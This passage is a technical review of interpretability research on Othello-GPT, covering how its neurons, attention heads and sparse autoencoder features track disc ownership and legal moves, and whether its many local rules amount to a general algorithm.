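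The full rule is therefore that the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled. The rule doesn't need to check D4, which is always filled because it is one of the four centre squares. The neuron followed this rule in all 50 games. It was off in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty and on in the other 44. In 37 of those 44 (84%), B4 and C4 were actually both "yours".

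The seven failures occur because the rule tests whether discs are present but not who owns them, so it doesn't detect whether the move flanked anything. In five of them, B4 was "yours" and C4 was "mine". That can only happen if B4 already belonged to the player who took A4, so the line ended at B4 and nothing in the column flipped. In the other two, B4 and C4 were both "mine", so the player who took A4 had no disc further down to complete the line. Cao and colleagues cite this neuron as part of a circuit for flanking, but that overstates its role, since the neuron responds the same way whether or not the column is flanked.

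Later layers corrected all these mistakes. The probe gave the right owner with a probability above 0.8 by the end of layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four games and layer 4 in two. Lin and colleagues saw similar reversals more widely, with the readings for individual squares often moving back and forth across layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many imperfect rules were adding up. However, they used a probe trained on layer 6 for every layer, so some of the reversals may come from applying it to layers where the encoding is slightly different.

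Lin and colleagues also report that the rule doesn't carry over to shifted positions on the board. Some shifts would make the rule less useful. In a column near the side, for example, the fourth square down is not a centre square, so it could be empty. But the rule would work equally well in the other central column, which mirrors this one, so a network with one general rule for edge moves would apply it in both. They do not list the shifts they tried, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from shifts that make the rule less useful.

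Even in the position where the case study began, this rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change in C4's reading. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation came from A4 being the latest move. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together contributed another 30% of the MLP's effect. They also push several squares in that column towards "yours", which suggests that the network has overlapping rules for the same move.

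### Copying colours from earlier moves

A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so the network only needs to find the most recent move that changed the disc and work out which player made it. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar proposes that attention heads do roughly this by copying each square's colour forward from earlier positions.

The labels "mine" and "yours" complicate the copying because they swap after every move. Unless it has been flipped, a disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now, and a disc that was "mine" two moves ago is "mine" again. An attention head applies the same fixed transformation to everything it reads, so it can't reverse the label for some positions and keep it for others. Two heads can solve this if one attends only to positions an odd number of moves back and always reverses the label, while the other attends only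 to positions an even number of moves back and always keeps it.

Othello-GPT has heads of both types. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes heads that attend only to one player's moves, which develop even in a single-layer transformer. Maar found that most heads in the eight-layer network are of this kind. Their attention hardly varies from game to game (average variance 0.0007), and they usually give less weight to earlier moves. A fixed scheme that assigns odd and even moves to different players should fail when a player passes, because the other player then moves twice in a row. That may be one reason the model's top move is more often illegal just after a pass.

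Maar gives an example at position 19 of a game, where Black is next to move. Before layer 1's attention, the encoding still has D3 as white, although D3 turned black at position 16. The attention heads correct it to black by giving extra weight to position 16, where the encoding records that D3 has just flipped. With invented weights, a weight of 3 for black from position 16 would exceed the combined weight of 2 for white from positions 17 and 18. Layer 1's MLP then adds the effect of the latest move, which flips D3 back to white.

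The example shows how the network can make progress with unfinished boards. Any one earlier position can be partly wrong, because the heads combine several positions and give a recorded flip more weight than an old estimate. The next layer can then do the same with slightly better boards. This process can still resolve only a limited amount of history. Maar found that each layer's board is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after that.

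To measure how much of the attention heads' work this explains, Maar reduced their input to the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the average residual stream. Maar then compared the owner the probe gave each square from the heads' output on this reduced input with the owner it gave from their normal output, ignoring empty squares. Over 64,000 games, the two matched 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. With only the "flipped" directions, they matched 76.8% of the time.

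If guessing would be right half the time, 81.8% agreement closes about 64% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, and 76.8% closes about 54%. The record of flips therefore explains most of that gap but leaves a good deal unexplained, which is why Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation. Maar forgot to include the directions for discs that a player has just placed, and including them might have raised the figure somewhat. The figure also measures agreement with what the attention heads normally write, not with the true board.

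Two other studies fit this account. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses sparse features to trace one case of the same kind of copying in layer 2's attention. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which later predictions do not influence what the network learns to compute at earlier positions. If the network relies on copying, earlier positions must hold a good board for later ones to read, so myopic training should weaken the encoding, and it did so considerably. This evidence is not very strong, because the model had only six layers and myopic training was less stable and produced worse predictions overall, so the weaker encoding could simply reflect a worse network.

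### Do single neurons flip discs?

Copying can at best recover the board as it was before the latest move, so something else has to apply that move's flips. In the D3 example, a single neuron, L1N1411, does this. Its weights fit the diagonal from C2 to H7. It seems to activate when C2 is "yours" and the latest move, at F5, G6 or H7, flips the discs in between. (A move to E4 would flip only D3, but E4 is a centre square, so nobody can play there.) Unlike L1N421, this neuron appears to detect something close to a real flanked line.

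Maar had seen many neurons with weights like these and expected them to explain flipping in general. Each flip rule in Maar's test specifies an end disc that is "yours", a direction, and one to six "mine" discs to flip. Each rule is a board pattern as the other player sees it one move later, so 960 can apply in a game. The test worked for L1N1411, but in general, keeping only the matched neurons reproduced the flips no better than ablating the whole layer, except in later layers.

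This is evidence against the idea that each flip rule has its own neurons and that those neurons are enough to carry it out. It is weaker evidence against local rules in general, for several reasons besides Maar's warning that the code may have a bug.

The matching may have missed many of the relevant neurons. Maar chose the cut-off of 0.17 because the activation function never falls below about −0.17, so a larger difference suggests that the neuron switches on when the rule applies. But most rules had few matching neurons or none. Where a rule had none, keeping the matched neurons was the same as ablating the whole layer, so the test could not have succeeded.

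The scoring also included changes that flip rules can't explain, because Maar looked at every square whose reading changed within a layer, from "not flipped" to "flipped" or the reverse. A neuron that corrects a false flip must be active when no flip has occurred, so it probably wouldn't match any rule in force, and Maar's procedure would have removed it. If the network makes rough estimates and then corrects them, as it did in the column below A4, the correcting neurons are an essential part of its method.

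Maar acknowledges that the test covered only a narrow set of exact rules. The neuron L1N421 follows a condition about filled squares that is not in this set, although it could still correlate with some of the flip rules. A network that flips discs using many such conditions would not divide neatly into 960 rules.

Wong considered a similar two-step account for the six-by-six model, in which the network takes the previous board and then applies the captures. Linear probes could read the previous board almost as accurately as the current one, which at first looks like good support. But the network would not need to store the previous board for this to work. Let o be +1 for a disc that is "mine" now, −1 for one that is "yours" and 0 for an empty square, and let f and p be 1 if the latest move flipped or placed the disc there and 0 otherwise. From the point of view of the same player,

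o before the move = o now + 2f + p

A flipped disc is "yours" (−1) now and was "mine" (+1) before, so adding 2 gives the square's previous value. A new disc is "yours" (−1) on a square that was empty (0), so there the correction is 1. The current board, the flipped discs and the new disc all have their own directions in the residual stream, so a linear probe can add them up to get the previous board, whether or not the network does.

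Wong also noted that updating the board one move at a time would need 31 layers even on the smaller board, yet the encoding is nearly complete after about five. Wong suggested instead that the network starts with a rough estimate of which squares a move captured and refines it in later layers. There is some evidence for the first step, since the small model's learned code for each move already points towards "yours" on squares that the move could capture. Wong did not trace a circuit for the refinement, and results from this model may not carry over to the full-size one. The smaller model's training games also contained no passes, so the odd-even scheme would always have worked. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* describes a still smaller model that reached 99.3% accuracy on the same board. Tracking captures on a small board evidently doesn't require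 the thousands of neurons per task that Othello-GPT has available.

### How far local rules explain the board

The case for local rules is much weaker for the board encoding than for legal moves. For legal moves, most patterns have a known detector, and ablations show that the network uses these detectors. For ownership, the only rule anyone has traced in comparable detail explains less than a quarter of one change to one square. Nobody has counted the neurons that follow such rules or shown that together they can produce the board, and Maar's attempt at something similar failed.

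The rules are also less reliable than those of the pattern neurons, because the board encoding is still incomplete at layer 1. L1N421's 84% is probably a reasonable example of what such a rule can achieve, though one neuron is too few to generalise from. "Bag of heuristics" describes this process well if most of the flipping works the same way.

The local rules seem to be concentrated in the step that works out which discs the latest move flipped. The circuit for empty squares and the copying of colours each apply much the same operation across the board, using attention heads that don't depend on which line or pattern is present. The copying is not completely uniform, since Maar found that different heads cover different regions. Even so, these circuits are closer to a general procedure than anything found so far in the stage that determines which moves are legal.

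That step is also the least understood. In the six-layer model that Zhang studied, most of the second-to-last-layer features that had no good formula appeared to compute the directions and squares of flips. Maar suggests repeating the failed experiment for a single square or rule and examining the flips that the matched neurons get wrong. If adding a few correcting neurons fixed most of these errors, a looser version of the local-rule account would still hold. If the errors remained until most of the layer was restored, flipping would have to depend on many neurons acting together, and rules for individual neurons would not describe it well.

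## Sparse features and whether the neuron is the right unit

The number of pattern neurons equals the number of rules only if each neuron handles one rule and each rule has its own neuron. Suppose neuron 1 is on when either of two patterns, A or B, is present, and neuron 2 is on only for A. A later layer can detect B by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's, using one positive and one negative weight. But someone examining neurons one at a time would find a detector for A and none for B. If the two patterns make different moves legal, Lin and colleagues would have left neuron 1 out of their count of 610 single-move neurons.

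Duplicate neurons cause the opposite error, because several neurons that detect the same pattern raise the neuron count without adding a rule. They affect the count of 610 but not the survey's coverage figures, which count patterns. Those coverage figures are too low if the network spreads some detectors over several neurons.

### Superposition

The main reason to expect mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties such as "D3 is yours") than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up any overlapping features that are present, an effect called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory.

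Two features can share a dimension with little error if they rarely occur together. A single number x can store features a and b as x = a − b. Setting negative values of x to zero recovers a, and doing the same to −x recovers b, with errors only when both are present. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance lost in this readout approaches zero, while any purely linear readout loses at least half.

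Individual board patterns are rare, so they could share directions in this way. Square ownership is a poor candidate because every filled square has an owner, so shared directions would interfere constantly. The network also has enough dimensions to represent the squares separately. The ownership and emptiness directions take up about 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Flipped discs, the latest move and the legal next moves would add about 60 each, for a total of about 304. Superposition would become necessary only if the stream also carried several hundred separate patterns. Directions can still overlap when they don't need to, as Wong found with move scores and board directions in the six-by-six model.

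Mixed neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions is enough to produce them. If two neurons have activations a + b and a − b, each responds to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions, and half the sum and half the difference of the activations give a and b exactly. Such rotations are more likely in the residual stream than among MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons.

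### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing without labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has a fixed direction of length 1 and an activation fᵢ that is zero or positive. The weighted sum gives an approximation x̂, and training minimises the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

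The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The second term also favours features that represent combinations of facts. Suppose the network stores "D3 yours" and "E4 mine" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. When both are true, using two separate dictionary features incurs a penalty of 2λ. One feature that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2 · λ, or about 1.41λ. For n facts, the penalties are nλ and √n · λ. If a combination is common and the dictionary has spare entries, giving it its own feature lowers the autoencoder's loss, even if the network stores and reads each square separately. Counting dictionary features can therefore mislead as easily as counting neurons.

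### Looking for the board in the dictionary

An early test on Othello gave poor results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and an autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 6. They looked for single features that identify one square's state with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a random position where a property holds gets a higher score than a random one where it does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

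Linear probes met this standard for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, failing only on the four centre squares. The autoencoder had features for nine of the combinations, and all of these features detected whether a square was empty. Moving to earlier layers and using separate weights for the encoder and decoder raised the number of combinations to 33.

The network was part of the problem, because Huben and colleagues had trained it on only 640,000 games and it predicted an illegal move 5% of the time. But in the discussion of their results, another team described very similar findings from the original Othello-GPT, so a weak network can't be the whole explanation.

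The sparsity penalty favors combined features, which probably contributed. One feature in the dictionary appeared to respond when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when the parallel line from E2 to E6 was. The penalty for representing such a line would be 5λ with five separate features, but is about 2.24λ with one combined feature.

Huben and colleagues also found features that seemed to detect legal moves. Some of them actually detected empty squares, and scored well because those squares were often legal moves when empty. Testing each feature only on positions where its square is empty would avoid this mistake.

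Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a more forgiving test alongside the strict one. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT, after its sixth layer (layer 5 here), and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each combination of square and owner, then averages these scores.
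- Board reconstruction uses every feature that indicates a fact with at least 95% precision. It predicts the fact whenever any of those features is on, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, by the same team, contrasts board reconstruction with the earlier search for one classifier per square state. The table gives the best Othello scores.

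| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An autoencoder can do well on reconstruction and badly on coverage if it splits one fact among several features. Suppose three features each indicate "D3 yours" without false alarms, but each catches a different third of the cases. Each has an F1 of 0.5, although together they catch every case. One would expect this kind of split if the features describe D3 in combination with its neighbours.

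The coverage figure may be too low. Cao and colleagues note that the scoring suite leaves out empty squares but still divides by all 192 square states, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If this limit applies to the score of 0.52, the real average is 0.78, and the gap in the table between this score and the probes' 0.99 is too large. The probes' score is above the limit, so Karvonen and colleagues must have calculated it differently.

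The low scores on the random network show that the autoencoders depend on something Othello-GPT learned, but not that the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that, on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Neither of Karvonen and colleagues' scores measures how well features detect the 960 board patterns, but the coverage formula would work just as well with patterns as with squares. Comparing the best feature with the best neuron for each pattern would directly test which is the better unit for explaining how the model finds legal moves.

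### Features in circuits

He, Ge and colleagues traced how features affect one another in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their network had only six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a dictionary on the output of every attention layer and MLP. In the last MLP, they found many features for legal moves, including one that directly raises the logit for b-3. In an early MLP, a feature for a newly flipped disc depended mainly on three attention features, one for each of three consecutive moves along a line. The attention heads supplied information about who owned the discs, and the MLP combined the three features like a logical AND.

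He and colleagues found these circuits on particular inputs and explicitly do not claim a general account of the network. Still, the circuits show how the choice of unit affects what one counts. All the detectors for one move can write along much the same direction, because they raise the same logit. A dictionary trained on the MLP's output can therefore merge them into a single "this move is legal" feature. The neurons keep the patterns separate because each neuron has its own input weights. An analysis of outputs that finds 60 features and an analysis of neurons that finds detectors for hundreds of patterns might both be right.

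He and colleagues also found much redundancy. The three largest contributors to one feature explained only a small part of its activation, and most of the other contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning. They had trained this network without dropout, so dropout may not be the only cause of redundancy in Othello-GPT. Some of the redundancy could come from the dictionaries.

Zhang replaced MLPs in the six-by-six model with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. The model's predictions stayed almost as accurate, so the transcoders must have kept most of what matters for them. On average, 10 to 30 features were active at once in each of the first five layers, but 228 in the last. Zhang then removed the least active features until accuracy began to fall. The last layer still needed 800 features. Decision trees described 494 of these with an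 F1 above 0.9, but only 2 with an F1 above 0.99.

In Zhang's model, the features are least sparse and hardest to describe in the last layer, possibly because that layer has to adjust the scores of all moves at once. If mixed neurons were the main obstacle to understanding how the network finds legal moves, separating their features should help most in the late layers. The comparison with Othello-GPT's neurons is indirect because the models differ, but it gives no sign that sparse features make the last step of the computation clearer.

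Zhang also showed that the model can depend on these features. In one game, Zhang switched off nine features in layer 4 that were all related to one fact, the presence of an opponent's disc on a particular square. The model's probability for a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, while switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. Switching off the related features one or two layers earlier did almost nothing. All six of Zhang's interventions used the same game, so they don't show how often such features matter.

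### Tile stability in random games

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports autoencoder features for disc stability, a more sophisticated property than the state of the board. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it, which makes it valuable. The activity of these features predicts whether particular squares hold stable discs, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The paper connects stability with board control and long-term planning.

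The training data make that connection doubtful. Du and colleagues trained their network on random games, so planning ahead would not improve its predictions. Stability might still help the network track the board without any planning, because a corner disc always belongs to whoever played it and the network can ignore flips there. That would be consistent with the features being most common in layers 1 to 3 (counting from 0).

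A simpler explanation is that these features may merely detect a filled corner. One feature has an AUROC of 0.950 for a corner and 0.905, 0.886 and 0.870 for the next three squares along the edge. Another feature's AUROC falls from 0.948 to 0.877 along a different edge. A corner detector would produce this decline because corner discs are always stable, and the team labelled an edge disc as stable only if a chain of neighbouring discs connected it to a corner.

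These labels also ignore colour. If a corner is black, the next disc along the edge is white and the square after that is empty, the labels count the white disc as stable even though Black can flip it by playing on the empty square. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their features vary between random seeds and may reflect arrangements of edges and corners instead of stability, which seems more likely.

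They also conclude that autoencoders reveal more distinct features than linear probes. In their maps, the autoencoder features concentrate on corners, edges and the centre. Their probe maps count the neurons whose weights align with the probe for "mine" on each square, and these neurons are spread across the board. However, they selected features by their activity and neurons by their weights, so the maps are not directly comparable. A network with detectors for patterns all over the board should produce a spread-out map of neurons anyway.

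### Reading legality directly

Cao and colleagues looked for a representation of legality itself in the original network. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one, left the earlier moves unchanged, and trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 at that move. The illegal moves were of three kinds: moves to a filled square, moves to an empty square that flank nothing, and moves legal only for the other player.

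The first probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy on held-out games and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, reached 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to filled squares, even though the network easily encodes which squares are empty. This may be because the square is filled after the move whether or not it was empty before, and no training game contained a repeated move from which the network could have learned to detect one.

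These probes classify a move that has already been played, which is a different task from listing the legal next moves. They could also succeed using by-products of the board encoding. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and Othello-GPT represents flipped discs along their own directions. A probe could therefore separate legal moves from moves that flank nothing by adding up those directions, however the network had worked out the flips.

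The same problem applies to the legal next moves, because a list of pattern rules and a compact loop would both have to end in scores that the network's final matrix can read linearly. Decoding legality therefore shows that the network computes which moves are legal, but not which procedure it uses.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the residual stream moves between one position in the game and the next:

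d = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

They adjusted d for the move number and compared the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. The detector's AUROC was 0.68 overall, 0.76 for flanking violations and 0.60 for moves onto filled squares. At the best threshold, it caught 66% of violations but flagged 32% of legal moves.

Because "mine" and "yours" swap after each move, a disc keeps its label only if it is flipped. An illegal move that flips nothing should therefore change more labels than a legal one, which makes the shorter steps for illegal moves hard to explain by a smaller change to the board. Something else must outweigh the label changes, perhaps the markers for flipped discs or changes in the scores of the next moves. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

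Measuring the steps in an autoencoder's activations improved the detector in some cases. The team compared eight types of autoencoder, each with 8,192 features and between 184 and 260 active at once. The best detector result, about 0.75, came from a gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight. Since autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity can differ this much on the same network, it is risky to treat any one of them as a list of the network's own features.

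### Single neurons reconsidered

Several studies from 2026 argue that single neurons are cleaner units than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the MLP neurons of language models form as sparse a set of features as autoencoders produce, and they used neurons directly to trace circuits. Nick Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) adds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

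The evidence on Othello-GPT's legal-move detectors fits this view fairly well. Hundreds of neurons each serve a single move, and those that respond to several patterns respond to closely related ones. But the survey left out mixed neurons, so it can't show how common the two kinds are relative to each other. More than half the neurons in layer 5 also have no good short formula.

Othello-GPT is also an easy case because each layer has more neurons than there are board patterns, whereas a language model must represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Clean detectors in Othello-GPT are consistent with recent findings about language models but add little support. The evidence is also weaker for the board encoding, where flipping discs may depend on many neurons acting together.

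Researchers could test how much the choice of unit matters by taking each pattern that has no single-neuron detector and checking whether two or three neurons together detect it with an F1 above 0.99. If so, the survey missed these rules because it examined one neuron at a time. If not, the network probably scores those moves without a dedicated detector for the pattern.

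## Whether many local rules amount to an algorithm

Counting neurons, groups of neurons or sparse features gives different totals, but on any count Othello-GPT finds legal moves with many small pieces. Lin and colleagues contrast such a collection with an algorithm that has a short description, and their best guess is that the network learned the collection. They don't set out the argument formally, but it seems to go like this:

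1. A general procedure for finding legal moves would apply one test to every square.
2. Each rule found in the network names particular squares, and it does not carry over to other parts of the board.
3. The network therefore has a collection of separate rules and no general procedure.

Several readers who replied to the post objected to the first step. They argued that the network cannot reuse a test, so even a general procedure would look like many unrelated checks inside the network.

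### Which rules recur across the board

The claim that rules don't carry over to other positions rests mainly on L1N421, a neuron with an ownership rule for the column below A4. Lin and colleagues could not find that rule at shifted positions. For legal moves, the evidence suggests that rules do carry over. Each neuron reads fixed squares because its input weights are fixed, but other neurons can apply the same test elsewhere.

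The pattern "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine" has 32 placements whose target is a playable square when it is slid around the board without turning. If coverage is similar for all kinds of pattern, between 24 and 31 of the 32 have a detector, depending on the F1 cut-off and the denominator. So the legality test recurs across the board as separate copies, and the disagreement is about whether a set of copies can count as a general procedure.

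### An exact rule written out in full

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper that uses Othello-GPT as an example, describes a move's legality as a global property of the board, which is fair for a network that starts from a list of moves. But once the board is known, legality can be checked locally. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, and each of the 960 patterns involves only three to eight squares in one line.

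One MLP layer can compute which moves are legal without error, using 960 neurons that each detect one pattern and raise the logit of the move that pattern makes legal. The layer therefore boosts every legal move and no illegal ones.

Far fewer neurons would do, because one neuron can cover every length of line from a target in one direction. Let t be the target and s1 to s7 the squares beyond it on the longest possible line. Let e be 1 for an empty square and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 for an opponent's disc and 0 otherwise, and let g be +1 for an own disc, −1 for an empty square and 0 for an opponent's disc. Then compute

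z = 64·(e(t) − 1) + 64·(y(s1) − 1) + 32·g(s2) + 16·g(s3) + 8·g(s4) + 4·g(s5) + 2·g(s6) + g(s7)

The move is legal along this line exactly when z is at least 1. The first two terms rule out moves where the target square is filled or its neighbour doesn't hold an opponent's disc. Beyond the neighbour, the nearest square without an opponent's disc determines the result, because its weight is larger than all the later weights combined. If s2 holds an opponent's disc, s3 holds the player's disc and the later squares are empty, z is 16 − 8 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the move is legal. If s3 is empty instead and the later squares all hold the player's discs, z is −1, and the move is illegal along this line.

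Of the 480 combinations of a playable square and a direction, 304 have room for a flank, so 304 neurons of this kind would cover all 960 patterns. In such a neuron, however, a small error in the encoding of a near square could outweigh the contribution of a far one. Splitting a line among several neurons can reduce this risk when the board encoding is slightly noisy, so neither a neuron that covers several patterns nor a pattern covered by several neurons is a sign of disorder.

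A complete set of pattern neurons would therefore implement the legal-move rule case by case. The word "heuristic", meaning a rule that is usually right, fits ownership rules such as L1N421's much better than it fits the pattern neurons.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay that discusses Othello-GPT among other networks, defines "heuristic" more broadly, as any local, simple and interpretable function learned from data, including Boolean operations and lookups. By that definition an exact pattern detector is also a heuristic, but then "heuristic" no longer contrasts with "algorithm". The essay accepts that search or planning could itself consist of heuristics, and that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. So the reliability of the legality rules is not really in dispute, and Lin and colleagues' contrast between heuristics and an algorithm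 comes down to the length of the description.

### Unrolled loops and bitboards

A compiler can turn the compact algorithm into the list without changing what it computes. The board has a fixed size, so the compiler can unroll the loops, which means replacing them with explicit checks. For C2 and the diagonal down to the right, the unrolled program would begin like this:

```
if C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine:            C2 is legal
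if C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 yours, F5 mine:  C2 is legal
```

Someone who saw only the unrolled program would find hundreds of checks on named squares. They might guess at the original loops from the order of the checks, but not if a machine ran all the checks at once.

A program can also find legal moves with a method that is both compact and parallel. Fast Othello programs often store the board as two bitboards, which are 64-bit numbers with one bit per square, one for the player's discs and one for the opponent's. Shifting the bits moves every disc one square in the same direction. In the code below, `&` keeps the squares that are in both sets of squares, and `|` joins two sets.

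```
for each of the 8 directions:
    run = shift(own) & opponent
    repeat 5 times:
        run = run | (shift(run) & opponent)
    legal = legal | (shift(run) & empty)
```

In the position from the federation's sample game, White's only disc is on E4. Shifting it up and to the left gives D3, which holds a black disc, and shifting again gives C2, which is empty and therefore legal. The same instructions find every other legal move in that direction in the same pass. A real program also has to stop discs from wrapping round the edge of the board.

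Bitboards show that parallel computation does not by itself require separate rules for separate squares. But they rely on a shift-and-compare operation that acts on all squares at once, and an MLP has no such operation. Its weights could store a table of where a shift sends each square, but every `&` would still need a neuron for each square and direction.

The method also needs seven comparisons in sequence, because each one uses the result of the last. Doubling the length of the shift at each step reduces this to four. In a transformer, each comparison would take an MLP layer, and Othello-GPT's board encoding reaches 99% accuracy only at the end of layer 4, which leaves three layers. The written-out list needs one layer and many neurons. Othello-GPT has plenty of neurons, so the list fits it better.

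### A network that cannot reuse a test

A transformer reuses its weights across the positions in its input. Othello-GPT's input is a list of moves, so the same neurons run at move 10 and at move 40. The weights are not reused from one square to another. The residual stream at each move holds information about all 64 squares. A neuron that tests the diagonal from C2 tests that diagonal at every move, and testing the diagonal from C3 takes another neuron.

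Unlike Othello-GPT, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a transformer that treats every square of the board like a token, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues describe in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Each of its MLP neurons therefore runs on all 64 squares with the same weights, so a single detector could serve the whole board, though sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the network learns such a general test. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela represents future optimal moves and that its output depends on them in some positions. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* leaves open whether this is general look-ahead or a set of specialised patterns several moves long.

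A general procedure in Othello-GPT would therefore have to appear as about 60 copies of its test, one for each playable square. Stating the rule in relative terms ("an opponent's disc next to the target, then one of the player's own discs") might not save anything, because the network would still have to apply it at every square.

Separate rules also need few parameters. A neuron has 512 input weights and 512 output weights, so 304 line detectors would use about 311,000 parameters, or 1.2% of the network's 25.3 million. Even a neuron for each of the 960 patterns would use only 3.9%, so training put little pressure on the network to develop a more compact method.

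The first step of the argument therefore fails for this architecture. If every procedure the network could implement would consist of rules tied to absolute squares, then finding such rules is not evidence against a general procedure.

### When a short description generates the rules

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, offers a way to distinguish many local rules from an algorithm without looking for reused parts. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) explains that the field treats computation as fixed hardware, with gates wired together to compute a function, rather than as a program that runs step by step. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits.

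That definition doesn't require the circuits in a family to resemble one another. A family of unrelated circuits can even "solve" problems that no program can, because each circuit can have the answers for its input size built in. Theorists therefore call a family uniform if one program can generate all its circuits, and a uniform family corresponds to an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

A fast binary adder computes each carry as an OR of ANDs. A carry reaches a digit if it starts at some lower digit and every digit in between passes it on. Flanking in Othello has the same form, with one of the player's own discs at one end, an empty square at the other, and an unbroken run of the opponent's discs between them. Each gate in the adder handles particular digits, but people still call the circuit an implementation of addition, because a short recipe produces it for numbers of any length.

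A short recipe also produces the Othello patterns:

```
for each playable square t, direction d and n from 1 to 6:
    if t + (n+1)d is on the board:
        output "t empty, t+d to t+nd yours, t+(n+1)d mine"
```

For Othello-GPT, a useful way to judge whether the rules amount to an algorithm is to measure how much shorter the recipe for generating the patterns is than a list of them. The formal definition doesn't help because the model handles only one size of board, and a program can generate any single circuit, if only by printing it gate by gate. Listing the 960 patterns as arbitrary combinations of squares and states takes about 27,000 bits. The recipe has fewer than 200 characters, which is less than 1,600 bits at eight bits per character.

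Missing detectors add little to the length of the description. If 238 patterns have no detector, which is the highest of the earlier estimates, specifying which ones takes about 780 bits. The recipe and its exceptions then take under 2,400 bits in total, while listing the remaining patterns separately would take about 20,000. By this measure, the known legality rules are close to a set generated by the recipe.

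That result partly reflects how Lin and colleagues searched. They scored neurons only against patterns the recipe produces, so any detector they found had to fit the recipe. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* warns of a similar bias toward simple heuristics, which researchers can recover more easily than complex structures.

### Reasons to doubt that the set is so regular

Defenders of the "bag of heuristics" description can reply that a generated set of rules would be complete, would treat equivalent squares alike, and would not contain rules that correct one another's mistakes. The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others.

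Every published figure shows incomplete coverage, but some gaps may come from errors in the board encoding or from detectors spread over several neurons. Lin and colleagues' summary figures don't show which patterns are missing. Gaps among long, rare lines would suggest that the network learned each rule separately, in proportion to how often it was useful.

Their figures don't show how evenly the detectors are distributed either. The average is about two for each line along which a flank is possible, but the number could vary widely between lines. The best, though indirect, sign of unevenness is that Singh and colleagues got weaker ablation results for the 12 squares around the centre. The legal-move rule gives no reason to treat those squares differently.

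Layer 5 provides better support for the reply. Every neuron in a written-out rule would have a short formula, but more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good one. This evidence is only suggestive because of the limits of the decision trees.

Mutual correction is well documented only for ownership, where later layers repair the mistakes of rules such as L1N421. For legality, the nearest equivalent is the suppression in layer 7, which may only even out the probabilities. Designed circuits also discard results. One type of adder computes each block of digits twice, once for each possible incoming carry, and keeps only the correct version. But the adder uses an exact condition to choose between the two, while Othello-GPT appears to settle conflicts between its ownership rules by their combined weight.

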